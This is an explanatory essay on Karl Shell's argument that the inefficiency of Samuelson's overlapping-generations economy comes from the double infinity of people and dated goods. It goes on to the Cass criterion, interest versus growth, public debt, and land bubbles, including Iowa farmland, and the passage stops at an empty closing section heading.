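# Karl Shell's double infinity and the inefficiency of overlapping-generations economies

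## Samuelson's puzzle: perfect markets that leave everyone worse off

In 1971 the economist Karl Shell published "Notes on the Economics of Infinity", a paper about an economy in which every market works perfectly and people still end up worse off than they need to be. Paul Samuelson had described that economy in 1958. It unsettled his colleagues because it was an exception to the theorem they relied on to argue that competition makes good use of a society's resources. Shell showed that the inefficiency comes from having infinitely many people together with infinitely many dated goods, and not, as was usually thought, from the inability of people who live centuries apart to trade with each other.

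Economists now call Samuelson's construction an overlapping-generations economy. It has no last date, people live for a few periods, and each generation's life overlaps with the next one's. Samuelson called it the consumption-loan model. Shell says on his web page *Overlapping Generations* that he coined the newer name to emphasise the demography. The model became a standard tool for studying pensions, public debt and money. Weil (2008), in *Overlapping Generations*, an essay for the model's fiftieth anniversary, explains why the result was awkward. The failure happens without any of the distortions economists normally blame, and in a setting that is in many ways more realistic than the one in which textbooks prove the theorem, where everyone is alive at the same time.

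### The theorem at stake

A *Pareto improvement* is a feasible change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no such change is possible. This is a weak requirement. If one person owns everything and everyone else starves, the allocation can still be Pareto efficient, since any change that helped the others would take something from the owner.

A *competitive equilibrium* is a set of prices and purchases such that everyone buys the best they can afford and every market clears, meaning that people want exactly as much of each good as there is. When time matters, economists treat bread today and bread next year as separate goods, each with its own price. The *present-value price* of a good is the amount paid at the first date for one unit delivered at a later date. These prices imply interest rates. If bread today costs 1 and bread next year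 costs 0.95, giving up one loaf now buys about 1.05 loaves next year, an interest rate of roughly 5%. Interest is therefore positive when present-value prices fall over time and negative when they rise.

According to the First Welfare Theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under standard conditions. In *Overlapping generations, intermediation, and the First Welfare Theorem*, Pingle and Tesfatsion (1991) credit Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone with first formulating it, and write that mainstream economists had largely come to regard efficiency as a necessary property of competitive equilibrium. The theorem does not cover fairness, but it does rule out an equilibrium in which everyone trades freely at market prices and everyone could still be better off.

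### One unit when young, none when old

Hellwig (2023), in *The Economics of Hilbert's Hotel*, gives a version of the simplest economy in which the theorem fails. It has one good, which perishes at the end of each date. One person is born at each date 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lives for two dates. Each of these people has one unit of the good when young and nothing when old. Another person is already old at date 1 and owns nothing.

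Everyone would rather eat late than early. A person who consumes c1 when young and c2 when old gets utility

c1 + 2c2,

so a unit in old age is worth twice as much as a unit in youth.

*Autarky* is the allocation in which everyone consumes only what they start with. Each person eats one unit when young and nothing when old, and gets utility 1. The first old person gets 0.

Autarky is a competitive equilibrium. Hellwig supports it with present-value prices that triple from each date to the next (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on), which implies an interest rate of about minus 67%. At those prices, a young person who sells their whole unit can afford only a third of a unit in old age. That is worth 2/3 in utility, less than the 1 they get from eating the unit while young, so nobody wants to trade and every market clears. Any prices that at least double from each date to the next would also support autarky.

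Replacing these odd prices with others would not lead to a better outcome. Whatever the prices are, the first old person owns nothing and so can buy nothing. The unit at date 1 therefore stays with person 1. Person 1 has then used up everything they own and cannot buy anything at date 2, so the unit at date 2 stays with person 2. The same reasoning applies to everyone who follows, so autarky is the only allocation this market can reach.

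In a *transfer chain*, each generation instead gives to the one before it and receives from the one after it, without end. At date 1 the young person, person 1, gives their unit to the old person. At date 2 person 1 is old and receives person 2's unit, and person 2 will later receive person 3's. Each of them now eats nothing when young and one unit when old, for a utility of 2 instead of 1. The first old person also gains a unit, so everyone is better off. The change is feasible because total consumption at each date is still one unit.

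The result also holds when people keep part of their unit to consume while young. If each young person hands over only a fraction x, their utility is (1 − x) + 2x, or 1 + x. Any such chain of transfers is therefore better than autarky, and utility rises with x.

### Why nobody makes the trade

It seems strange that no one arranges an exchange that would benefit everyone. The Economist (2017) retold Samuelson's model as a parable about an island of tall cacao trees that only the young can climb, where fruit rots quickly in the sun. The old are hungry but have nothing the young want, because the fruit they picked in their own youth has spoiled. A young islander would gladly give up fruit now for fruit later, but only the next generation could repay it, and they don't exist yet. By the time they do, the islander is old and has nothing to offer them.

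Pingle and Tesfatsion describe this as the absence of a double coincidence of wants, the condition for barter in which each party has what the other wants. Any two neighbouring generations meet only once, and when they do, one has all the goods and the other has nothing to give in exchange.

The chain also needs an endless future. As The Economist put it, "If the scheme must ever end, it cannot even start." Suppose everyone knows that the world ends after date 100. Person 100 is young at the last date and will have no old age. Giving the unit away would leave them with nothing, so they refuse. Person 99 foresees that refusal, expects no repayment and also refuses, as does person 98, and so on back to person 1.

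A government could not produce a Pareto improvement here by making the gifts compulsory. Compulsion would raise the utility of 99 people from 1 to 2 and feed the first old person, but lower person 100's utility from 1 to 0. To leave person 100 no worse off, the government must let them keep their whole unit. Person 99 then gets nothing in old age and must keep their whole unit too, and the exemptions spread back to date 1 just as the refusals did. Autarky is therefore Pareto efficient when there is a known last date, even one a billion generations away. The First Welfare Theorem holds in all such cases and fails only when there is no last date.

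### Samuelson's interest rate and the uses of money

Samuelson's 1958 paper, "An Exact Consumption-Loan Model of Interest with or without the Social Contrivance of ...", has a slightly richer set-up. *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics* (Lee 2019) describes three adult ages, two of work and one of retirement, meant to represent about forty-five years of work and fifteen of retirement. Samuelson deliberately excluded all durable goods, so people cannot build houses or store grain, and can provide for retirement only through loans to one another or through transfers.

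With three ages, the middle-aged can lend to the young and collect in the next period. But at an interest rate of zero, the middle-aged want to save more for retirement than the young want to borrow, so the market rate falls below zero. In a population of constant size, everyone would do better at a rate of exactly zero.

More generally, Samuelson found that the interest rate to aim for equals the rate of population growth, and he called it the "biological" rate of interest. If a transfer chain has eleven young people for every ten old ones and each young person gives one unit, each old person receives 1.1. Each member therefore gives one unit when young and gets 1.1 when old, a return of 10%, which is the growth rate of the population. This return doesn't depend on how patient people are. It continues because, in Samuelson's phrase, "new generations are always coming along".

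Maurice Allais had built such a model before Samuelson, in the second appendix of *Économie et intérêt* (1947), while working in a Paris bureau of mining statistics. The Economist quotes a scholar who said the work had the misfortune to appear in French.

An endless future makes the chain possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the two-period economy, a young person who keeps their own unit and still collects from the next generation gets a utility of 3, compared with 2 if they give their unit up. The chain therefore needs a way to ensure that only people who gave can receive. Samuelson thought that custom and law could do this, and Lee quotes him on cultures whose members have "entered into binding social contracts". Pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay today's retirees, are a familiar example.

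Money, the other contrivance and the one in Samuelson's title, requires no law about giving. Suppose the first old person holds a slip of paper with no use of its own. They sell it to person 1 for a unit of the good, person 1 sells it to person 2 at the next date for another unit, and so on forever. Everyone consumes exactly what they would under the transfer chain, but each step is now a voluntary purchase. No one is tempted to cheat, because someone who never bought the slip has nothing to sell in old age.

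But the slip has value only if each generation expects the next to accept it. Otherwise it is worthless from the start and the economy is back in autarky. Pingle and Tesfatsion find both outcomes in a more general version of the two-period economy with a constant population. It has exactly two equilibria with a constant interest rate. One has no trade and a negative rate. The other has a rate of zero and is Pareto efficient, but it requires the first old person to begin with a claim on goods, which the slip provides here. So money can remove the inefficiency, but the definition of competitive equilibrium does not guarantee that it will. Money would also fail if there were a known last date, because the last young person would not buy the slip.

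A profit-seeking firm could also arrange transfers from young to old. Pingle and Tesfatsion add a company that borrows from the young, repays them when they are old, and distributes its earnings to its shareholders. In the two-period economy above, a young person will lend the whole unit in return for anything over half a unit in old age. The company could therefore collect one unit at every date, pay slightly more than half to the old, and keep almost half a unit, forever. Autarky cannot persist if anyone notices this opportunity, and Pingle and Tesfatsion conclude that the standard model is inefficient because nobody in it is looking for such profits.

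### The explanation before Shell

The slip of paper and the company both link people who cannot deal with each other directly. Most economists in the 1960s thought the lack of such a link caused the inefficiency, at least as Shell remembered it. In Spear and Wright (2001), *An Interview with Karl Shell*, he describes the "folklore" of the time that the model was inefficient because of natural restrictions on who can take part in which market. For example, Buck Rogers, the comic-strip hero of the twenty-fifth century, cannot trade with George Washington. Shell disliked the name "consumption-loan model" partly because it encouraged this way of thinking.

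Cass and Yaari's *A Re-Examination of the Pure Consumption Loans Model* (1966) was an early return to Samuelson's argument. Their companion piece from the same year, *A Note on the Role of Money in Providing Sufficient Intermediation*, appears from its title to focus on intermediation. According to Pingle and Tesfatsion, Earl Thompson argued in 1967 that an inefficient outcome of this kind is inconsistent with a perfectly competitive market for private debt. This also suggests that the trading arrangements may be at fault.

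The folklore is appealing, partly because it fits the island, where the climber's only possible creditors and debtors come from the wrong generations. It also fits the way many economists learned the model. Shell's interviewers recalled that Neil Wallace, who taught it as a sequence of markets opening one after another, had left them with the impression that the inefficiency had something to do with Buck Rogers and George Washington. The explanation also makes the puzzle less troubling, because economists already knew that markets can go wrong when some people are shut out of them. If it is correct, the waste should disappear in an imaginary economy where everyone who will ever live gathers in one place before date 1 and trades goods for every date at once.

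## Shell's argument and Hilbert's hotel

Shell tested the folklore by supposing that such a market exists, with George Washington, Buck Rogers and everyone else who will ever live meeting in one room before date 1 to trade goods for every date. As Shell told Spear and Wright, the equilibrium does not change, because neither man has "anything that the other guy wants". Each can use only food delivered in his own lifetime, which is in the eighteenth century for Washington and the twenty-fifth for Rogers.

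The two-period economy behaves the same way. Person 50 owns the good of date 50 and wants only the goods of dates 50 and 51, so meeting person 1 opens up no trade. The first old person can now meet everybody but still owns nothing, so autarky is still the only equilibrium. The reasoning depends on what people own and want, not on who can meet whom.

### One budget for a whole life

Someone might object that the single market changes the rules by giving each person one budget for everything they will ever buy, while real people earn and spend date by date. Shell's interviewers recalled that graduate students at Minnesota couldn't understand how economists could write down one budget per person when most of these people could never trade with each other.

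Shell's answer comes from Irving Fisher, the early twentieth-century theorist of interest. Suppose a young person with one unit eats c1, lends s at interest rate r and eats the proceeds in old age. They face two constraints:

c1 + s = 1 when young, and c2 = (1 + r)s when old.

Eliminating s leaves one:

c1 + c2/(1 + r) = 1.

Here 1/(1 + r) is the present-value price of the next date's good divided by that of this date's good. The combined constraint is therefore the same as the person's budget in the single market, so they can afford the same combinations of c1 and c2 whether they trade at both dates or only once.

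This requires perfect borrowing and lending. Shell and Yves Balasko added a caveat that Fisher had missed. If people can lend only by holding money, and money is worthless, they cannot carry purchasing power forward, and the two constraints bind separately. In the two-period economy this makes no difference to autarky, since nobody wants to save at autarky's prices.

Shell thinks restrictions on who can trade can do harm by producing "sunspot" equilibria, in which a random event with no effect on anyone's resources or tastes still moves the economy because people expect it to. But he finds that the restrictions have no effect in Samuelson's economy, where nothing is random and everyone foresees prices correctly.

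Balasko and Shell's later work gives stronger evidence against the folklore. They proved that every competitive equilibrium in these economies is *weakly* Pareto efficient, meaning that any Pareto improvement must change consumption at infinitely many points. Shell calls such improvements "chain letters." A finite group therefore cannot gain by rearranging its own consumption. If the inefficiency came from missing trades between particular people, some finite group should be able to.

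### Where the proof breaks

Shell located the trouble in the proof of the First Welfare Theorem. Take a competitive equilibrium and suppose that some feasible alternative makes everyone better off. The usual proof derives a contradiction:

1. At the equilibrium prices, each person's bundle in the alternative costs more than their budget. Otherwise they would have bought it.
2. Adding up over everyone, the alternative costs more than the total value of everything people own.
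3. A feasible alternative uses no more of any good than there is, so it can't cost more than that total.

The last two lines contradict each other, so no such alternative exists. If some people are only as well off as before, their bundles cost at least their budgets and the argument still works, provided that people always want a little more.

In the two-period economy, the autarky prices are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The transfer chain gives person 1 a unit that costs 3, but their budget is only 1. Person 2 gets a unit that costs 9 on a budget of 3. Everyone's new bundle costs more than their budget, as the proof requires.

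The first old person and persons 1 to 3 together receive bundles costing 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40, but they own goods worth only 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. The gap of 27 is the price of the unit that person 3 takes from person 4. Every such finite group has a deficit equal to the price of the unit it takes from the next person in line. A last person would bear the deficit, but the line never ends, so nobody does. Across the whole economy, the cost of the bundles and the value of the goods are both infinite, so the first does not exceed the second and the contradiction disappears.

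An equilibrium can be efficient even when the theorem's proof fails. At an interest rate of zero, present-value prices are constant and the total value of resources is again infinite, yet the equilibrium with money described earlier is Pareto efficient. When the total value is infinite, the theorem doesn't guarantee efficiency, and whether the equilibrium is efficient depends on how prices change over time.

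### The hotel

Shell had nearly finished the paper when he left MIT in 1968. The *American Economic Review* rejected it despite two very positive referee reports, and its editor said that acceptance was impossible "with these reports". The *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 1971. Before the paper appeared, the economist Avinash Dixit had reminded Shell of a similar double infinity, Hilbert's hotel, which has infinitely many beds for infinitely many travellers.

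For a long time nobody knew whether the mathematician David Hilbert had invented the hotel. Kragh (2014), in *The True (?) Story of Hilbert's Infinite Hotel*, traced it to Hilbert's unpublished lectures in Göttingen, dating them in one place to January 1924 and in another to the winter semester of 1924–25. The hotel has infinitely many rooms, all of them full, when a new guest arrives. The manager moves the guest in room 1 to room 2, the guest in room 2 to room 3, and so on, which frees room 1. Hilbert attached no great importance to the example. It became better known when the physicist George Gamow put it in a popular book in 1947, jokingly citing a volume of Hilbert stories that was never written.

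Kragh also quotes a 2006 poem by Lawrence Lesser that describes a chain of transfers. A guest at the hotel can't pay the bill, so the man in room 19 pays it, the guest in room 20 pays that man's bill, and so on without end.

Hellwig turns the hotel into an economy by giving the guests property and preferences. Guest n owns room n and cares only about rooms n and n + 1. Guest 1 values room 1 at 1 and room 2 at 2, guest 2 values room 2 at 2 and room 3 at 4, and the values keep doubling. Every room has a market, and all the markets are open at once.

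If the rooms are priced at 1, 3, 9 and so on, everyone stays where they are, because each guest would prefer the next room but it costs three times what their own would sell for. Yet if they all move up one room, every guest's utility doubles and room 1 is left empty for somebody else.

Suppose instead that the hotel has just as many rooms and guests, but each room is worth half as much as the one before. Prices that fall by a third from each room to the next (1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on) now support an equilibrium in which every guest stays put. These prices add up to 3. Because the total is finite, the proof holds, and no rearrangement of the guests is a Pareto improvement.

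In Samuelson's economy, room n corresponds to the good at date n, and guest n to the person born at that date. Moving up a room means consuming in old age instead of youth, and the newcomer who takes room 1 is the first old person. The hotel has no dates, and all the guests are present together and can trade with each other. The inefficiency remains, so the folklore explains little of it. Acemoglu (2016), in *Economic Growth Lecture 7*, likewise introduces the "problems of infinity" with a static economy of infinitely many households and goods.

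### Does it take both infinities?

On his web page *Overlapping Generations*, Shell attributes the theorem's failure "solely" to the unbounded horizon. He is more exact in the interview, where he blames the combination of infinitely many dated goods and infinitely many people. The theorem holds if either number is finite.

The first case has infinitely many rooms but only one person whose preferences count. Hellwig imagines a king who occupies the whole hotel with an infinite retinue. If the king wants everyone to move up a room, they move, so no inefficiency can remain. Models with a single consumer who lives forever have this structure, so they cannot produce Samuelson's result.

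The same holds for any finite number of consumers. A person with infinite wealth could always afford more and would have no best bundle, so in equilibrium each person's wealth must be finite. The total wealth of finitely many people is then also finite, and the proof works. With infinitely many people, each can have finite wealth while the total is infinite.

Peter Diamond, another economist at MIT, pointed Shell to Gerard Debreu's work on economies with finitely many consumers and infinitely many goods. According to Stephen Spear and Warren Young's 2023 book *Overlapping Generations*, Debreu showed in 1954 that prices can support efficient allocations as competitive equilibria in models with an endless horizon. Takashi Negishi extended the result in 1960 to any finite number of consumers who live forever. This result is the converse of the First Welfare Theorem, but it shows that an endless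 horizon alone doesn't cut the link between markets and efficiency.

Spear and Young also describe a way to turn an overlapping-generations economy into one whose consumers live forever. In 1974 Robert Barro treated each line of parents and children as a family whose members leave bequests. If the bequests are always positive and maximise the discounted sum of all the generations' utilities, the family behaves like one such consumer. People are still born and die, but for the purposes of the theorem there are no longer infinitely many separate consumers.

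Impatience does not guarantee that goods at distant dates will have low prices. People in the two-period economy are about as impatient as anyone could be, since they care nothing about what happens after their own old age. But as Hellwig points out, for every date, however remote, someone cares a lot about consumption then. Their demand can keep the price of that date's good high.

If there are infinitely many people but only finitely many goods, and the supply of each good is finite, then the total value of resources is finite and the proof works again. If each person owned a unit of the same good, its supply would be infinite, and the meaning of "feasible" would become unclear because the units could be redistributed so that everyone gets two. Shell's economy avoids this problem because the amount of each date's good is finite, just as each room in the hotel holds one guest, and the chain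 of transfers never uses more than is available.

Economists still describe the model in Shell's terms. *Existence and Calculation of Optimal Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies* (2025) distinguishes these economies from classical ones by their "double infinity of households and dated commodities."

### Credit limits, missing firms and markets at infinity

Shell accepts that limits on credit also cause inefficiency. People who can't borrow against future income may miss trades that would benefit both sides. But this happens in finite economies as well, so Shell treats it as a separate source of inefficiency that can exist alongside the double infinity. Relaxing the limits would not solve Samuelson's problem.

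Pingle and Tesfatsion disagree with the standard definition of equilibrium. They compare Samuelson's economy to Robinson Crusoe alone on an island with food that keeps. If economists forgot that Crusoe can store food when they defined his equilibrium, they could find an "equilibrium" in which he eats everything while young and goes hungry later. Nobody would call that a market failure. Pingle and Tesfatsion add a profit-seeking firm to the overlapping-generations model, and they think economists who leave it out have made the same mistake.

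Besides ruling out autarky, they prove that the firm's problem has a solution only at an interest rate of zero. At any negative rate, the firm's potential earnings are unlimited, and at a positive rate, its debts outgrow the economy. At zero, the equilibrium is Pareto efficient and the firm pays no dividends.

The result needs some unusual assumptions. The firm takes prices as given and faces no rivals, and it tries to make its smallest dividend as large as possible, because maximising the present value of its earnings has no solution. More importantly, its earnings depend on the double infinity. In a finite economy, a go-between who trades at equilibrium prices takes in goods worth exactly as much as those it hands out, and earns nothing. This firm can earn something because it can repay old lenders with new loans forever, a possibility that Pingle and Tesfatsion say Shell alluded to in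 1971. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that the waste would last, but it doesn't offer a different explanation of what causes it.

Donald Brown and John Geanakoplos offered a reading much closer to Shell's. In *Overlapping Generations Models of General Equilibrium*, Geanakoplos (2008) attributes the model's odd properties to a lack of market clearing "at infinity", not to incomplete markets.

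Suppose every hotel room has the same price and each guest prefers the next room to their own. In a hotel with 100 rooms, guests 1 to 99 each sell their room and try to buy the next, while guest 100 has no next room and stays. Nobody wants room 1, and guests 99 and 100 both want room 100. The surplus at one end matches the shortage at the other, as it must whenever everyone spends exactly their budget (Walras' Law). Adding rooms moves the shortage further away. In the infinite hotel, room 1 is still unsold, but no room has too many buyers.

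Brown and Geanakoplos used nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics in which one can calculate with infinitely large numbers. It allows the hotel to have a last room, whose number is infinitely large, and the shortage is there. Shell described this as a reinterpretation of the double infinity and told Spear and Wright that it "tidied up" his argument.

*Walras' Law and Nonoptimal Equilibria in Overlapping Generations Models* (2001) shows, for a quite general version of the model, that a competitive equilibrium is inefficient if and only if this balancing of surpluses and shortages breaks down near that equilibrium. Geanakoplos adds that the balance returns if the economy contains land or if everyone is uniformly impatient.

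## When the inefficiency occurs: prices, growth, debt and land

Only some economies with infinitely many people and dated goods are inefficient. Balasko and Shell's 1980 theorem on weak efficiency narrows the search for the inefficiency by ruling out any Pareto improvement confined to finitely many people and dates.

The usual proof of the First Welfare Theorem still works for a change that affects only finitely many generations. If the change affects only people born before date 100, for example, they have the same goods to share as before, and those goods have a finite value. An improvement can avoid the proof's contradiction only if it continues forever.

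Spear and Wright also report that Shell stated the converse, that any weakly efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium at some set of prices. An equilibrium is therefore fully efficient unless an endless chain of transfers could improve on it, and its prices are enough to determine whether one could.

### Following a chain from date to date

Suppose an economy has one good, one person is born at each date, and everyone consumes some of the good in both periods of life. Let p_t be the present-value price of the good at date t. In a transfer chain, the person who is young at date t gives up e_t of the good and, when old, receives e_(t+1) from the next person born.

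In equilibrium, people are just willing to exchange a tiny amount at market prices. For a tiny gift, then, the goods a person receives must be worth at least as much as the goods they give. A larger gift requires a premium, because each further unit given up in youth hurts more than the last and each further unit received in old age helps less. The premium grows with the square of the gift, so the person accepts the chain only if, approximately,

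p_(t+1)e_(t+1) ≥ p_t e_t + k p_t e_t².

The number k measures how strongly preferences curve, meaning how quickly people become less willing to give up consumption at one age for more at the other as they trade more.

Now write v_t = p_t e_t for the value of the gift at date t. The condition becomes

v_(t+1) ≥ v_t + k v_t²/p_t.

The value of the gift, v, has to keep growing, so its reciprocal 1/v has to keep falling. When gifts are small, 1/v falls by about k/p_t at each date. It can never reach zero, because no gift is infinitely valuable, so the chain can continue forever only if these falls add up to less than the starting value, 1/v_1. If the sum of the terms 1/p_t is infinite, every chain eventually breaks down, however small the first gift. A finite sum allows the chain to continue, provided the first gift is small enough that 1/v_1 exceeds the total of the falls.

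This gives the Cass criterion. With suitably curved preferences, an equilibrium is efficient exactly when

1/p_1 + 1/p_2 + 1/p_3 + … = ∞.

David Cass introduced the test in 1972 to study capital accumulation. In 1980, Balasko and Shell, and separately Masahiro Okuno and Itzhak Zilcha, adapted it to economies like Samuelson's. Hirano and Toda (2026), in *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover*, prove in full that an infinite sum implies efficiency.

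Suppose prices triple from each date to the next (1, 3, 9, 27, …) and k is 1. The sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … is 1.5, so the equilibrium is inefficient. If the first gift is 0.1, then 1/v starts at 10 and never has to fall below 8.5. The gifts needed to keep everyone satisfied shrink quickly, from 0.1 to about 0.037 and then 0.013. If each generation gives 0.1 instead, everyone gets more than they need and is better off.

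If prices are constant at 1, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. A first gift of 0.1 now requires a second of 0.11 and a third of about 0.122. The increases are small at first, but by date 13 the young person would have to give almost two units, which is impossible if the economy has one unit of the good at each date. A first gift of 0.01 only delays the failure until a little after date 100. The equilibrium is therefore efficient, even though total wealth is infinite.

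This result requires curvature. Suppose each person starts with one unit when young and none when old, and has utility c1 + c2, so they don't care when they eat. Autarky is an equilibrium at constant prices, and the sum is infinite. But if every young person gives their unit to the old person, each of them still eats one unit over their life, while the first old person gains one. The gifts never have to grow because k is zero. Okuno and Zilcha found that the test can also fail when preferences are curved but the curvature has no positive lower bound across generations.

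An equilibrium can be efficient even if the interest rate is negative at every date, because the test depends on how fast prices rise. If prices are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the interest rate is always negative, but the sum of the reciprocals, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so the equilibrium is efficient. If prices are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the reciprocals add up to about 1.64, so the equilibrium is inefficient. The interest rate approaches zero in both cases.

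An economy may also have no efficient equilibrium. In *Existence and Calculation of Optimal Monetary Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies*, Dognini (2026) cites examples from Cass, Okuno and Zilcha (1979) and proves that an efficient equilibrium with valued money exists if people are sufficiently inclined to save.

### Interest against growth

Economists usually state the test by comparing interest with growth. Let R be the interest factor, the number of units a lender gets back at the next date for one unit lent now, and let G be the factor by which the economy grows between dates. As in Samuelson's growing population, a transfer chain gives its members a return equal to growth, so they get more from it than from lending in the market if R is below G.

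The Cass criterion gives the same answer. With a constant interest factor, p_t is proportional to 1/R^t. Multiplying each price by G^t to allow for growth makes the terms of the sum proportional to (R/G)^t. The sum is finite exactly when R < G, so under the curvature condition the equilibrium is inefficient in exactly that case.

This rule applies when both factors are constant. When they vary, efficiency depends on their whole future path. Suppose interest stays below growth for a thousand years and then above it forever. The sum is infinite and the equilibrium is efficient, because a chain begun in the low-interest years would eventually have to satisfy people who could do better in the market. So a long record of low interest rates isn't enough to establish inefficiency.

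### Capital, public debt and pensions

In Samuelson's model, people have nothing durable to save in. In 1965 Peter Diamond published a growth model in which people save by owning capital, such as machines, and found that the market outcome can still be inefficient. Workers who want to provide for old age keep buying capital even when its return is poor, because they have no better way to save. The economy can accumulate so much capital that R falls below G.

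Suppose there are three young people for every two old ones, so G is 1.5, and a unit of capital returns 1.2 units a generation later. Suppose also that the young in every generation each invest 0.01 units less and give that amount to the old. From the next date on, each old person collects 0.012 less from capital but receives 0.015 from the young, a gain of 0.003. The first old people gain the full transfer. Everyone can consume more because the economy was investing more in capital for each new generation than it earned from existing capital. As capital becomes scarcer, its return R rises, and the gains stop when R reaches G.

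With the same numbers, a worker who pays 100 into a pay-as-you-go pension collects 150 in old age, against 120 from capital.

Public debt can do the same without compulsory contributions. The government borrows 100 from each young person and gives the money to the old. A generation later it owes each lender 120, but there are now 1.5 young people per lender, so it can repay the debt by borrowing 80 from each young person. The next generation lends 64 each. The government never raises a tax, and debt per person shrinks. The rollover would fail if R were 1.8 instead of 1.2, because each generation would have to lend 20% more per person than the last, until the young could no longer lend enough.

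The rollover also raises the interest rate, R, because people who buy bonds buy less capital. The higher rate leaves less room for further debt, so a government can borrow too much even if R began below G.

### Land

The main objection to the practical relevance of this inefficiency is that real economies contain land, which yields rent forever. If rents grow as fast as the economy and the interest rate stays below the growth rate, the present value of all future rents is infinite, and so is the price of land. Nobody could buy it, so the economy can't be in equilibrium. Maurice Allais made this argument in the 1947 appendix that anticipated Samuelson's model.

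The same point follows from the return on land. If the price of land grows at the same rate as the economy, an owner earns G from the rise in price alone. Rent raises the total return above G, and other safe assets must match that return.

Hirano and Toda prove that if land's share of income stays above some positive level, every equilibrium is efficient and debt rollover is impossible. Suppose land always receives at least 5% of income. Land has a finite price, so its rents have a finite present value. The present value of all income is at most twenty times that, so it is finite too. The proof of the First Welfare Theorem, which breaks down when this total is infinite, therefore works. The result holds for almost any preferences and lifespans, but it assumes that there is no uncertainty and that trading costs nothing.

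Land can lose this power if its share of income shrinks towards zero, which can happen when the workforce grows and producers can easily substitute labour for land. Hirano and Toda study the case in which rents grow more slowly than the economy, but faster than the interest rate that would prevail if people had almost nothing to save in.

For example, suppose income grows by 3% a year and rents by 1%, and the interest rate without assets would be minus 1%. If land became very cheap relative to income, savers would have almost nowhere to put their money, and the interest rate would fall towards minus 1%. But at that rate, rents that grow by 1% have an infinite present value, so land can't be that cheap. Its price must keep pace with income even though its rents don't. The price then exceeds the present value of all future rents, and the excess is a bubble. Buyers pay it because they expect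 to resell the land, as people do with Samuelson's money.

Hirano and Toda prove that, under an additional condition on preferences, every equilibrium of this kind is efficient. The bubble gives savers the store of value they lack in Samuelson's economy. The government can replace some or all of the bubble with debt that it rolls over forever. If it gives the proceeds to landowners, the price of land falls by the amount of the debt, and nobody's consumption changes. Rolling over debt therefore does not necessarily correct an inefficiency. Spending the proceeds on something else would change what people consume, so the theorem does not imply that the debt is free money for the government.

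A shrinking land share does not guarantee efficiency either. Hirano and Toda construct an economy with productive land, no bubble and an interest rate below the growth rate, in which a small tax on the young, paid to the old, is a Pareto improvement.

### Iowa farmland

Hirano and Toda look for a bubble in Iowa farmland. Relative to US GDP, cash rents fell by 37% between 1994 and 2025, while land values doubled. Annual rent fell from 7.5% of the land's price to 2.3%. A bubble would produce this pattern, but so would lower interest rates or expectations of faster rent growth.

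They compare nine districts of the state to distinguish between these explanations. If land sells for 10 times its annual rent in one district and 20 times in another, then without a bubble, buyers are accepting annual rents of 10% and 5% of the price. If buyers everywhere become willing to accept two percentage points less, the ratios rise to 12.5 and about 33, which are proportionally further apart. If a bubble instead adds 10 years' rent to both prices, the ratios become 20 and 30, which are proportionally closer together.

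The spread of prices relative to rent across the Iowa districts roughly halved. The model without a bubble fits the district prices poorly. It also requires the rent that buyers accept to fall by 5.3 percentage points, while the real interest rate fell by only 2.4 points. The preferred model includes a bubble that appears around 2002 and makes up half the average land price by 2025.

These estimates depend on the strong assumptions that the bubble adds the same number of years' rent in every district and that other differences between districts stay stable. Rising demand for recreational land in low-rent districts could also bring prices together. The land values are experts' estimates, not sale prices. When the data go back to 1978, the statistical test rejects the preferred model, because the land boom that collapsed in the 1980s doesn't fit a bubble that keeps growing. Hirano and Toda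 call the evidence consistent with a bubble, but not proof of one. Even a proven bubble wouldn't show that the economy is inefficient, since their theory describes efficient economies with bubbles.

### The cost of selling land

Hellwig (2020), in *Dynamic Inefficiency and Fiscal Interventions in an Economy with Land*, challenges the land argument by dropping the assumption that trading costs nothing. He was responding to a German debate. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had argued that the world's demand for savings was large enough to justify more public debt, and Stefan Homburg had replied that land ruled out the inefficiency that more debt would correct.

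Hellwig's model has a constant population and land that yields a fixed harvest. Sellers lose a fixed percentage of the price. If the harvest is one unit and selling costs 5%, at a price of 10 the harvest is worth 10% of the price and owners make money. At a price of 25 it is worth 4%, and they lose 1%. People with enough to save will still push the price that high, because they have no better way to provide for old age. The interest rate is then negative, while the growth rate is zero, so the equilibrium is inefficient. This can happen however small the percentage cost is, if people want to save enough.

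A pension scheme can improve on this outcome if it wastes less than landowners lose in transaction costs. Hellwig puts the cost of a property sale at about 10% of its value in the United States and 9% to 16% in Germany. Running a pay-as-you-go scheme costs about 0.7% of spending for American old-age and disability insurance and about 2% in Germany.

These figures do not show that land is a losing investment. In the model, people buy land when young and sell it when old, so it is a losing investment only if the selling cost exceeds a generation's rent. At Iowa's 2025 yield of 2.3% a year, thirty years of rent come to about 69% of the price, far more than a 10% selling cost. Land would have to be about seven times as expensive relative to its rent for the selling cost to cancel out the rent. Nobody knows whether selling costs would still rise in proportion at such prices. Hellwig's argument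 does refute the claim that land makes inefficiency impossible, which is all he says it is meant to do.

He adds that the problem would still matter if real economies were found to be efficient, because they already have money and public debt. In his model, money can have a stable positive value only if the economy would be inefficient without it. Real money has other uses, such as making payments easier, so its existence is weaker evidence of such inefficiency than he suggests. But an economy may still be efficient because of its money and public debt.

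### Measuring it

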